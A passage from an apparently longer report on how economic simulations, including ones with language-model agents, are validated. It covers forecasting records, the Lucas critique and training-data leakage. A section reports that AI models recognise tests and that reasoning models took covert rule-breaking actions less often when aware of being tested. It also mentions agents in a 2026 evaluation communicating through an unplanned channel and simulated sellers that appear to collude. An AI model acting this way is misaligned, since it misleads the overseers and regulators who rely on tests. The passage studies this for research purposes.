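Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late. The rival models also used revised data, so the test is better evidence of how the models rank than of how accurate any of them would be in practice. The test period starts after the 2008 crisis and ends before the pandemic, so it does not show how the model performs in the conditions where agent-based modellers most expect an advantage.

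### Do the agents matter?

If a forecast's accuracy comes from the agents' rules, very different rules should make it less accurate. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) tested this with a model of Austria that had the same 64 industries and type of production function but otherwise different agents. It reports competitive forecasts using about 1/183,000 as many agent-steps (an agent-step is one agent acting once), and concludes that most of the accuracy comes from the input-output table.

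That conclusion may overstate the input-output table's contribution. The AR(1) model has no such table, yet it forecast Austrian GDP as well as the model by Poledna and colleagues did. Two agent-based models could produce similar forecasts just because both start from the current state of the economy and growth changes slowly. To isolate the table's effect, a modeller would have to scramble the table and see whether the forecasts get worse.

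*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tests a model developed at Oxford on 38 countries and reports smaller forecast errors than an earlier model of the Austrian type. The paper attributes the improvement to more realistic rules, data on individuals and systematic calibration, but the overall comparison can't show which of the three was responsible. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, the Oxford model forecast consumption well with one calibration method, but neither model predicted investment well.

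This disagreement matters for AI-economy simulations because their builders put most of their effort into the agents. A good forecast would not by itself show that a simulation's language-model agents are realistic. The builders would also need to replace those agents with crude ones and check that the forecast gets worse.

### Forecasting a recession after the fact

*Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (Hommes and Poledna, 2023; journal version *Forecasting economic crises*, 2026) extended the Austrian model to the euro area and tested it on a period that includes the 2008 crisis. Each agent in the model represents a thousand people or businesses. Firms can borrow more when their assets are worth more, so a fall in asset prices reduces lending and investment.

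Hommes and Poledna tested their agent-based model on forecasts starting in each of 48 quarters from 2005 to 2016. One year ahead, its GDP errors were 30% smaller than those of an AR(1) model, and a standard DSGE model's were 34% smaller. Three years ahead, the reductions were 70% and 69%, so the two models were about equally accurate on GDP. Hommes and Poledna conclude that their model outperforms the DSGE model, which is true for interest rates and household consumption, but only for forecasts more than one quarter ahead.

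More strikingly, they claim that the model predicts a severe recession around the worst phase of the crisis without any outside shock. The simulated recession is milder than the real one because the global downturn lies outside the model. When the researchers feed in the actual fall in exports, the model reproduces the depth of the recession and the slow recovery. This version is not a forecast, because nobody knew in early 2008 how far exports would fall.

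The version without them provides better evidence than most simulations of the crisis, because its parameters came from earlier data and it was also tested on the quieter quarters. A model that always predicted disaster would have scored badly. But Hommes and Poledna designed it to meet requirements that economists listed after the crisis, so hindsight influenced the design, though not the parameters.

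### A housing bubble and a pandemic

In *Quantitative agent-based models*, Farmer (2025) reviews several models he helped build. One simulates the housing market of Washington, DC, with up to 100,000 households that rent, buy, borrow and sell. Sellers initially ask a little more than the price of similar houses, then lower their price if nobody buys. Buyers expect recent price trends to continue for a while.

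Farmer and his co-workers set each part of the model separately from data on individual behaviour, such as census data for housing budgets and estate agents' records for selling strategies. They did this without looking at the series they wanted to reproduce, because they could easily have fitted the bubble by adjusting the parameters until simulated prices matched real ones. They then ran the model from 1997 to 2010.

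The model reproduced the bubble reasonably well. Simulated prices peaked too early and slightly too high, and simulated home ownership was around 60%, when the true rate was between 65% and 70%. The team compared nine features of the market rather than prices alone, which gave the model more chances to fail.

Farmer calls the end of the run "in a sense, a 13-year-ahead prediction", but adds that outside inputs strongly influenced it. Each year the team fed in the actual interest rates, lending standards, and household arrivals and departures. A forecaster in 1997 wouldn't have known that banks would soon relax lending standards. The run therefore tests whether the simulated households respond realistically to easier credit, but it doesn't test whether the model could have warned of the bubble.

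The team then held lending standards at their 1997 level, and the simulated bubble almost disappeared. Farmer concludes that looser lending was the main cause. The model's match with history supports this only indirectly, because lending did loosen in the real Washington, so there are no data to compare with the simulation in which it stayed tight.

In May 2020, before the outcome was known, Farmer's group used the pandemic model to predict that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower because of the pandemic. The eventual figure was 22.1%.

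The model works day by day. An industry produces less if it lacks workers, customers or an essential input. Steelmakers can't do without iron, for instance, but they can manage for two months without the management consultants they normally pay for. Industry experts judged which inputs were essential for each of 52 industries. When one industry runs out of stock, its customers may have to cut production the next day, so shortages spread.

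There was no earlier pandemic from which to estimate the parameters, so the group took them from the literature or made educated guesses, and later found that they had little effect. A follow-up analysis concluded that the forecast had been lucky in a few places but had mostly succeeded for the right reasons. The predictions for individual industries were also reasonably good, which is harder to achieve by luck than one accurate total.

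Yet one forecast isn't enough to tell how large the model's errors usually are. The forecast also dates from 8 May, more than five weeks into the quarter, when the lockdown was already in force. And Farmer says that "in a sense this model is not even an agent-based model", because no agents make decisions in it. Its success is therefore evidence for careful modelling of supply chains rather than for simulating households and firms.

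### The NASDAQ simulation

The NASDAQ study that Axtell and Farmer mention dates from the late 1990s, when the exchange was planning to reduce its tick, the smallest possible price step, from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to 1 cent. The exchange commissioned Vincent Darley, Alexander Outkin and colleagues to build a simulation of its dealers and investors.

The simulation suggested that a smaller tick could widen the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. The usual expectation was that the gap would narrow, since it can't be smaller than one tick. Some traders do no research and offer a slightly better price than someone else's order. With a tick of 1 cent, this costs them almost nothing, and if many traders do it, prices carry less information about what a share is worth.

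NASDAQ completed the change in 2001, and the gaps narrowed on average. This counts against the warning but doesn't quite refute it, because the warning depended on how many traders used the tactic. A warning that something "could" happen is difficult to score without a probability, a date and a measurable outcome. The episode shows that an institution can use a simulation to look for problems before it changes its rules, which may be valuable even when the problem doesn't appear. But the episode is weak evidence that the simulation can forecast.

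Farmer advocates agent-based modeling but is cautious about its overall record. He thinks large agent-based models can match the accuracy of mainstream models of the whole economy, and says that whether they can do better "remains an open question".

### How researchers validate simulations built on language models

Simulations that use language models have a much thinner record. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. The review is in the 2026 volume of *Artificial Intelligence Review*, and an earlier version was titled *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

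Of the 35 studies, 15 relied only on what the review calls subjective validation, and 22 used it as their main method. The term covers judgements of whether a simulation looks plausible and loose comparisons with a known social pattern, such as people's tendency to follow a crowd. Twelve studies used judgement by people or a language model as a main method, and 2 more used it as a supporting one. Fourteen used comparison with known patterns as a main method, and 12 used comparison with data from real people. Some studies had more than one main method.

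In some studies, experts (often the researchers themselves) or paid online workers judged plausibility. Others asked a language model such as GPT-4 to rate the simulated conversations, which is cheap but circular, and language models tend to favour their own output. Human judges are also unreliable. Untrained readers struggle to tell simulated conversations from human ones, even where statistical comparisons show that the simulated ones are longer, more polite and more articulate.

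Validation against real data can also miss the behavior being studied. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation meant to show how a social network's algorithm affects its users. Matching the style of real posts is little evidence that the simulation captures this effect, so the researcher should check whether simulated users share and react to content as real users do. In a simulation of an AI economy, a worker's complaints about losing a job might sound natural even if the worker cuts spending far less than a real person would.

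Most of the studies also drew their conclusions from a single run. Cost is probably one reason. Larooij and Törnberg work out the price of a simple simulation with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a language model. At prices from June 2025, a run costs $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Trying ten values of each of two parameters, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and so costs $5,000 or $100,000. (The review puts the second figure at half a million dollars, which doesn't follow from the prices it gives.)

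The review is limited because one person classified all the studies and the search took place in March 2025. The review covers only simulations of human behaviour, so it isn't evidence about how well researchers validate simulations of deployed AI agents. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, an improvement on older agent-based work, where such comparisons were less common.

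### Predicting something that happens once

Ten years of Austria's quarterly GDP figures were too few to show whether an agent-based model's three-year forecasts were better than a poor statistical model's. An irreversible loss of human influence over the economy could happen only once. If a simulation wrongly predicted that it would not happen, it would be too late to correct the model and try again. Nobody would know whether a simulation's warning had been right if governments acted on it.

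Macroeconomists already complain of having too little data. Farmer counts about 300 quarterly observations since the Second World War, and one of his students found that the standard series contain only about 500 bytes of information, about as much as a short paragraph of text. There are no observations of an economy in which AI systems earn most of the income.

A simulation can be useful without predicting anything, but anyone who uses one to estimate how likely a danger is needs evidence that it predicts well. Nobody can test the main prediction, so researchers have to test smaller ones.

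#### The next deployment

Suppose an online marketplace is about to let sellers hand their pricing to AI agents. Before the launch, researchers could publish a simulation's forecast of how prices will change over the next three months, then compare it with what happens. This would be a real forecast, like the one for the UK in 2020, and a series of launches would allow repeated tests.

The forecast should include probabilities, which researchers can evaluate with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a simulation gives a 90% chance of a price rise, it scores 0.01 when prices rise and 0.81 when they don't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a simulation does better than that only if its average score is below 0.25.

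The simulation also needs a simple benchmark to beat, such as a forecast that prices will change as much as they did after the last launch. The AR(1)'s results in Austria show how hard such benchmarks are to beat. Most launches will probably resemble the one before, so a simulation could build a good record without being able to foresee the unusual launch that goes badly. A company may also change its plans after an unfavourable forecast, which makes the forecast impossible to score.

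#### Platforms where AI agents already interact

A simulation could also be tested against Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Holtz's data cover its first three and a half days. A team could calibrate a simulation to those days and predict how the network would look a month later. Any change in the simulated network would then have to come from the agents' behavior, whereas a simulation calibrated to the whole period could match the real change by tuning.

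Payments between agents would be more relevant to economics. If a simulation used only data from the rise in x402 payments and predicted the later collapse on one of the payment systems, it would deserve some credit. It would deserve more if it also predicted the cause, because a fall in artificial traffic means something different from a loss of interest among businesses. The weak records matter here too, because a forecast can't be more reliable than the data used to score it.

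A researcher can also create new data in a sealed market. For example, a simulation calibrated to markets with three AI sellers could predict prices in markets with ten, before anyone runs them. This tests whether a result holds at a larger scale, which is important because the simulations are much smaller than the economy. But the customers in a sealed market are still simulated, so success there doesn't show that the simulation would predict a real market.

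#### Holding back known episodes

A modeller can also set aside a past event and see whether the model predicts it. One candidate is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour while automated trading programs bought and sold rapidly. A modeller could calibrate simulated trading programs to ordinary days, add the large sale that regulators identified as the trigger, and see whether prices collapse. The test should also include days when large sales caused no crash, because a model that produces crashes on those days too may simply be unstable.

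For political questions, it may be easier to test a model on held-out countries than on held-out years. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their workers, which resembles the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear if AI profits replace wages. A modeller could fit the political part of a simulation to some oil-producing countries and predict how much influence citizens have kept in others. Norway would be a useful held-out case because it was a stable democracy before it found oil, so a model that considered only revenue would get it wrong.

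Oil never replaced most human work, however, so even a perfect score would leave the most important part of the scenario untested. Partial tests also check an argument one assumption at a time. If a prediction depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true after testing, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

### When the answer is in the training data

Holding back an episode to test a model works only if the model has no other access to it. A traditional agent-based model contains only what the modeller puts in, but a language model's training data include newspapers, history books and economic research. A simulated investor in 2008 may therefore sell shares because the underlying language model was trained on accounts of Lehman's bankruptcy, rather than in response to conditions in the simulated market.

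Memorised data can make a simulation with no forecasting ability look accurate. Suppose a simulation must predict whether growth rose or fell in each of many past quarters. Its language model has memorised the answer for 60% of the quarters, and the simulation guesses the rest at random. It gets the 60% right, plus half of the remaining 40%, for a total of 80%. For quarters after the training data end, its accuracy drops to 50%.

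The training data also contain the research itself, so forgetting the dates doesn't solve the problem. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may only reproduce published findings. This is a particular risk for studies that validate a simulation against well-known social patterns, the most common main validation method in their review. If language-model agents form echo chambers, they may do so because of how they interact or because the training data contain many descriptions of echo chambers.

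Telling the model to ignore what happened after 2008 is unlikely to be enough, since the instruction doesn't remove that knowledge from its weights. Researchers can disguise the episode by changing names, dates and places. One study in the review simulated the world wars with disguised countries, then revealed their identities to see whether the results changed. A change suggests that the model relies partly on memory, but it may do so even if the results stay the same, because it may recognise the alliances of 1914 under any names.

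A better check is to change a fact that should affect the outcome. If simulated banks fail in a replay of 2008, researchers can give them twice as much cash and run the simulation again. If the banks fail just as often, the simulation is probably repeating the historical record. Where possible, researchers can also use a model trained only on text from before the event, though such models are likely to be less capable than the ones companies deploy.

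Leakage has a different meaning when the agent under study is an AI system. A deployed trading agent will also have accounts of the flash crash in its training data, so a simulation of how it trades today should include that knowledge. However, if the agents avoid the flash crash in a replay, that does not show that they would avoid a new kind of crash that nobody has written about.

The cleanest test uses events that occurred after a language model's training data end. An event from March 2026 is a fair test for a model whose training data stop in 2025, but it may be useless for the next version, whose training data may include it. Researchers who want to compare successive models on equal terms therefore need a steady supply of new events, or private records that no developer has used for training. Simulations of people face a further difficulty because, as Larooij and Törnberg point out,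 language models can behave erratically in situations that differ greatly from their training data. Simulating households in an economy that no longer needs their work would put the models in such a situation.

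## Behaviour that changes with policy, learning and new AI models

A model that forecasts well can still be wrong about the effects of a new policy, because people respond to the policy and their behaviour may no longer match what the modeller measured beforehand. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique. It also applies to simulations of AI agents, and those agents can change in ways economists never had to consider.

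### A tax credit that firms expect to end

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas raised the objection against the large statistical models of the time. These models consist of people's decision rules. The best rule depends on circumstances, including policy, so a change in policy changes the model.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and capital costs the firm 14% a year. Using the machine for a year then costs 29, because the firm owes 114 and has a machine worth 85. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of a new machine to 90 and the value of the used one to 76.5. The firm now owes 102.6 after a year, so a year's use costs 26.1.

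If the credit will be gone next year, buying now is a much better deal, because the used machine will be worth 85 again. The table shows what a year's use costs under three patterns that firms might expect:

| Expected pattern | Year without the credit | Year with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent once introduced | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
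| On and off in alternate years | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, firms' demand for equipment rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. An economist who has seen only permanent credits might find that a 10% credit makes firms want 100 more machines, and treat this as a rule. The rule fits the past perfectly, but when the credit comes and goes, switching it on adds about 450 machines in the second case and nearly 700 in the third. Lucas assumed that firms adjust within a year, and noted that slower adjustment would probably make the error somewhat smaller.

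A good forecasting record doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well a few quarters ahead and would probably improve. Forecasters kept them accurate by correcting the equations whenever recent predictions had been off, but this doesn't help compare untried policies. Similarly, the Austrian model's results for 2010 to 2019 are little evidence of how its households would respond to a tax they had never faced.

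### Why fixed rules are exposed

Most macroeconomists responded to the critique with DSGE models, in which households and firms make new plans when policy changes. Agents that follow fixed rules cannot do this. If the bank in Mark I announced that interest rates would double next year, no firm would hurry to borrow before then, because firms in the model look only at the past quarter. The tipping point that Gualdi and colleagues found therefore holds for firms that never change how they make decisions.

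*A basic macroeconomic agent-based model for analyzing monetary regime shifts* (2022) is a clear case, because it is meant to study policy changes. Its agents follow fixed rules, base their expectations on simple averages of past events, and can't learn. Even if these rules describe people accurately today, the model leaves out any change in the rules people would use to save or borrow under a new monetary regime.

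A modeller can rewrite the agents' rules by hand. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh et al., 2025) gives the example of a housing-market model by John Geanakoplos and co-workers, who had to redefine the agents' behaviour after regulations changed. But the evidence for the new behavioural rules may exist only once people have lived under the new regulations, and a government wants the prediction before it adopts them.

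### What agent-based modellers reply

Some rules of thumb adapt to new conditions without anyone rewriting them. Farmer describes a common way to sell a house, in which the seller asks about 5% more than similar houses have recently fetched, then cuts the price by about 10% each month or so that the house doesn't sell. If similar houses sell for 400,000, the seller asks 420,000, then 378,000, then 340,200. A sale at the lower price becomes a benchmark for the next seller, so asking prices fall in a slump even though everyone still follows the same rule. Farmer thinks heuristics like this may pass the Lucas critique in many circumstances.

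However, the rule adapts only to the factors it includes. A new tax on empty houses would give sellers a reason to cut prices sooner, so the 10% measured before the tax would be wrong.

In a model of financial booms that Farmer helped build, an investment bank borrows more when prices have been calm, based mainly on the last two years. Its borrowing pushes prices up until the market crashes, and when the bank is large enough, the cycle repeats roughly every ten years. The simulated bank makes the same mistake each time. A real bank that had been through two such crashes might stop trusting a two-year average, but it might not, because the two-year window is standard in the industry. Records of what banks did after earlier crashes are better evidence than any general argument about rationality.

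Modellers can also let the agents' rules adjust and check whether the result holds. Ashraf, Gershman and Howitt found that inflation above 3% a year substantially damaged their agent-based economy, but reducing it below 3% made no significant difference. The finding held qualitatively when they changed the model in ways that partly address the critique. This shows that the result doesn't depend on behaviour staying exactly the same, though it doesn't prove that real people would respond as the modified agents did.

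The defenders' last reply is that the usual remedy also rests on an assumption. To calculate the effect of the tax credit, Lucas supposed that firms know how often it comes and goes. He was assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. He conceded that this assumption fails when policy follows no announced pattern, and that the response may then be impossible to predict. He concluded that a government that wants to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them its policy plans.

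Policy can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to forecasting, as *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. One explanation is that parents stopped feeling obliged to come on time and treated the fine as the price of a service. A model of parents with perfect foresight but no sense of obligation would have predicted that fewer would come late.

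These replies do not refute the basic logic of the critique. It shows that behaviour may change with policy, but not by how much. Economists have disputed its practical importance since the 1970s, when Keynesians doubted that it explained the decade's combination of inflation and unemployment. Agent-based modellers who assume no response and equilibrium modellers who assume a perfect one both need evidence about how people actually adjust.

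### Agents that learn by trial and error

Farmer considers learning the most powerful answer to the critique. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The modeller specifies the reward, and the agent learns its own rule for choosing actions. *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* (2020) applied this approach to a model of influenza and to a minority game, where players do best by choosing the less popular option. The trained agents could outperform the models' original adaptive agents, but an agent that earns more than a person would is not necessarily a better model of a person.

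Learning doesn't solve the problem if it ends before the policy changes. Evans and colleagues observe that most modellers who use learning train agents to follow one fixed rule, and must retrain them if, say, tax rates change. The alternative is to vary the policy during training and show it to the agents, so that they learn a rule such as "work this much when the tax is that high".

In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, simulated workers and a tax planner learned in response to each other. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The planner set income tax rates and learned which ones best served society as a whole. The workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which a model with a fixed rule for labour supply would have missed, and the planner had to set taxes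 that worked despite this.

Evans and colleagues generalised the design. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The leader chooses the characteristics of the environment, θ. Each follower learns a rule

π(action | what the agent observes, θ)

that maximises its own reward, and the leader looks for the θ with the best results given those responses. If θ is a set of tax rates and the leader is rewarded for social welfare, the result is a tax policy. If the leader is rewarded for matching real data, the same program calibrates the model.

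Their most relevant test for the Lucas critique concerns a dealer who quotes buying and selling prices and cares about both profit and market share. The researchers trained one rule across many weightings of these two goals and compared it with five rules, each trained for a single weighting. The one rule closely reproduced the behaviour of all five without retraining. However, the researchers note that the range of weightings used in training must be wide enough, and the result is not evidence of how the rule would behave under a kind of policy that never appeared in training.

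The modeller also still decides what the agents want. In the tax simulation by Evans and colleagues, a household's reward is

log(consumption) − hours^(1+ζ) / (1+ζ)

where ζ determines how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. Take a single period with no saving and a flat tax that the household never gets back. With this reward, the best number of hours is the same whatever the tax rate, because the tax makes work pay less but also makes the household poorer, and the two effects cancel. Replace log(consumption) with consumption and set ζ to 1, and a 20% tax cuts hours by 20%. A perfect learner would find either answer, depending on which reward the modeller wrote down.

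Learning also takes time that people may not have. A simulated household can practise under thousands of tax systems before the modeller records its behaviour, whereas a real one may face a major reform once or twice in a lifetime. Trained agents are therefore a better guide to where behaviour might eventually settle than to the first year after a reform. Modellers can make the agents less capable, for example by penalising them for processing information. When Evans and colleagues did this with simulated producers and fitted the penalty to a laboratory market, the average error in matching human participants' prices fell from 0.013 to 0.005. They measured the error on the same experiment they had used for fitting, so it remains unclear whether the fitted penalty would hold in another market.

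### What came after the AI Economist

Later platforms were larger and covered more of the economy. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EconGym*, argue that policies learned in a world of wood and stone transfer poorly because it is so far from a real economy. They count 10 individual agents in the AI Economist and 10,000 in TaxAI, a later tax simulator. But most of the platforms they compare still study a single problem, usually taxation. Their own platform, EconGym, has 11 types of household, firm, bank and government, and they list 25 questions it can address, from delayed retirement to negative interest rates. It can run trained agents, language models and fixed rules in the same economy.

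In one set of experiments, AI agents guided by classical economic methods did best in complex settings, as measured by goals defined within the simulation. The result shows which methods solve the simulated problem well, but a real pension reform could still fail if retired people behave differently from the simulated ones.

Researchers have also turned to language models to save labour, data and computing power. *EconAI* (2026) argues that an expert must recalibrate hand-written rules for each new setting, and that training agents avoids this work but requires data and computing power, both scarce when the subject is a whole economy. It instead uses a single language model, without training it for the task, to play many different households and firms.

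### Language models that react to a described policy

A researcher can introduce a new tax to a language-model agent just by describing it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that this makes such agents less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, because they can reason about a change in their environment. It also presents the researcher's lack of direct control over a language model's behaviour as an advantage, because economists distrust simulations in which the researcher programs the agents and then reports what they did.

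The same lack of control makes the agent's response harder to explain. Anyone can read, dispute and replace the reward used to train a household by reinforcement learning, but a language model playing a household has no such formula to inspect. Its response comes from training on large amounts of text and any further training by its developer. If it spends only part of a temporary tax rebate, the cause may be reasoning about future income, repetition of a textbook answer, or the word "temporary" in the prompt. These explanations predict different behaviour under an unfamiliar policy. Small changes in wording can also change the response.

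A researcher could use the tax credit to test an AI purchasing agent by telling it how likely the credit is to be there next year, varying that probability in small steps, and checking whether its orders change by sensible amounts. The researcher could then disguise the credit, for instance as a supplier's discount that may expire. An agent that orders sensibly only when it sees the words "investment tax credit" has probably learned the example rather than the reasoning. Passing the test would show only that the agent responds coherently, which people often don't do.

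When researchers simulate a deployed AI agent, they want to know how it responds to a described policy, wherever that response comes from. The Lucas critique then applies mainly to the agent's owner. If a regulator starts fining shops for prices that stay too high, the shops may rewrite their agents' instructions, restrict what the agents can do, or switch to another developer's model. A simulation that keeps the same instructions before and after the fine leaves out the shops' response, as Mark I leaves out firms that borrow early.

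### When the agent itself is replaced

Developers also change the agents for reasons unrelated to economic policy. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and several newer models since. While a survey of how households save still describes mostly the same households a year later, a researcher who ran a market simulation with GPT-5 that summer could have seen two newer models released before finishing the paper.

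An AI model's behaviour can change between versions with the same product name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. That example is old and concerns arithmetic rather than bargaining, but strategic behaviour may be no more uniform. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 came out in the same month, yet they responded very differently to the layout changes that Ye and colleagues tested.

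It is therefore best to treat a result about one model as a result about the version tested, and to record the test date. Researchers can rerun a simulation whenever a major model appears, which is much easier than repeating a field study. If prices stay high with six successive models, the cause may lie in the market's rules or in something the models share, whereas a result that appears with only one model may soon be out of date. It is also worth testing markets where businesses use different models, since they don't all upgrade at the same time.

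A different kind of change occurs if companies retrain agents on the outcomes of their own market. Suppose ten shops each retrain their pricing agent every month on whatever earned the most. In the first month, undercutting pays well, so all ten agents learn to do it. By the second month, it earns much less because everyone does it, and the agents learn something else. A simulation with frozen agents describes only the first month. Simulating later months would require including the retraining, which is expensive with large models and depends on knowing what the companies reward.

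### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the simulation as a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked language models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing. The models were better at recognising tests in which they acted as agents than tests that were ordinary chats.

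Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. Later that year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They found evidence that OpenAI's reasoning models took such actions less often because they were aware of being tested. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date, though a more capable model may well be better at spotting a test.

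Even a moderate ability to spot tests can distort measurements of an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks a market's rules 10% of the time when it believes the market is real and 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of simulations as tests, researchers will measure a rate of 2.8%. A regulator who relied on that figure would underestimate how often the agent breaks the rules in a market it believes is real by a factor of more than three.

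Economic simulations are probably easy for AI agents to recognise. A ten-round market with two firms, round numbers and a stated aim of maximising profit looks more like a textbook exercise than a business. Researchers can use real product lists, invoices and customer messages instead. They can also check how often agents mention a test in their written reasoning, though an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. The best check is to compare an agent's behaviour in the simulation with records of the same agent at work, where a company will share them.

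People in laboratory experiments also know that they are being watched, but economists can give them real stakes in an artificial market by paying them according to their decisions. There is no obvious way to do the same for a language model.

### A closed list of actions

Agents can do only what the program allows. In the tax simulation by Evans and colleagues, a household chooses only its working hours and the share of income it saves. It can't hide income, emigrate or campaign against the government. If the simulation produces no tax evasion, we learn nothing about evasion, because the program doesn't allow it.

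Agent-based modellers once hoped to avoid this limitation, but the program usually still defines what a new product can be. Fagiolo and colleagues write that equilibrium models often assume every product and technique is known at the outset, while agent-based models let agents search for new ones. They add that real firms introduce new products partly to change the rules of the game in their own favour. A simulated firm may discover a cheaper way to make its good, but it won't invent subscriptions or bribe an inspector unless somebody has written code for it.

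Newer platforms have the same constraint. Mi and colleagues define in advance what each type of agent can observe and do. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's idea into a simulated experiment. The system accepts only hypotheses that its simulator's variables can express. If an idea doesn't fit, the system must report what is missing and suggest a clearly labelled substitute. This is sensible because the researcher at least learns that the simulator can't address the original question.

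Language-model agents can write any proposal, but the program still has to translate it into a permitted move. The Prisoner's Dilemma program that Ye and colleagues used would record an agent as a defector if the agent kept answering with an offer to share the points.

The omission matters most for safety research, where the dangerous behaviour may be something nobody thought to list. In 2026, agents in a real evaluation communicated through a channel nobody had planned. A simulation in which agents could send each other only prices would not have revealed this possibility.

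Adding actions to the list agents choose from helps only with dangers somebody has already imagined, and an option labelled "collude" may prompt behaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur. Researchers can instead give agents general tools, such as email, a file system and the ability to run code, and record every attempt to do something the program doesn't support. Even a failed attempt shows what an agent might do with more freedom. But the simulation can't show what would have happened next, so if an agent tries to bribe an inspector, someone has to decide whether the inspector accepts.

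## What simulated markets of AI agents have shown

Most market experiments with language-model agents are small, with a few buyers, a few sellers and one good. They are easier to judge than a whole simulated economy, because economists know what theory predicts for such markets and often what people do in them. Some results are alarming. In one market the sellers seem to collude, and in another they undercut each other until most are bankrupt. But the rules that researchers write for these markets can produce striking results even when the agents' behavior contributes little.

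### People and random traders in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. The economist Vernon Smith tested double auctions with people in experiments published in 1962. He gave each buyer a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. In one market, 11 buyers had maximums from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers had minimums at the same values. The equilibrium price was $2.00, because six buyers could pay that much and six sellers could accept it.

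None of the traders knew this, yet prices moved towards $2.00. The gap was typically about 24 cents in the first of five rounds and 7 cents in the last.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether traders' shrewdness explains a market's efficiency, meaning the traders' total gains as a share of the largest possible gains. They first ran markets with people as a baseline, as *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) recounts, then replaced the people with programs that named prices at random. Programs that ignored their own losses produced only noise. When Gode and Sunder barred each program from buying above its limit or selling below its minimum, efficiency rose to nearly 100%, about the same as with people.

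The restriction also affects who trades first. Suppose each buyer in Smith's market bids at random between zero and their limit. The buyer with a limit of $3.25 bids above $2.00 about 38% of the time, and the one with a limit of $2.25 about 11%. The buyer with a limit of $1.50 never does. Buyers who value the good most therefore tend to trade early, and so do the sellers with the lowest costs. As they leave, the remaining traders have a narrower range of prices to offer, which is how Gode and Sunder explained their result, according to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009). Without the restriction, everyone could end up trading, and the total gain in Smith's market would then be zero because the buyers' limits and the sellers' minimums have the same total.

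Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' intelligence. Some economists have objected that prices in the simulations don't really converge, and that the ban on losing trades is part of the traders' design, not the market's, since a real exchange lets people make bad deals. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that the random traders also did worse than people on profit dispersion, which measures how far traders' profits are from what they would earn at the equilibrium price. So intelligence affects how the gains are divided, even if it adds little to their total.

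Models with random traders are useful even to someone who thinks real traders are clever. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) describes random-trader and equilibrium models as approaching bounded rationality from opposite sides, since random-trader models start with agents who hardly think and equilibrium models start with agents who think perfectly. If both give the same answer to a question, the details of how people reason may not matter much for that question.

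### Language models in Smith's market

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put language models in Smith's market with the same limits and minimums. The program repeatedly picked a trader at random from those who had not yet traded, up to 300 times per round. That trader saw its own limit, the best current bid and ask, and the history of offers. It could then improve on the best price on its side, accept the other side's price, or do neither. The researchers ran five rounds with each of three models and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives results for the first and fifth rounds, with dispersion as the typical distance of prices from $2.00, in per cent of that price:

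| Traders | Trades | Average price ($) | Dispersion (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 5 → 6 | 1.80 → 2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 2.33 → 2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79 → 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 2.00 → 1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47 → 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 1.94 → 2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83 → 72 |

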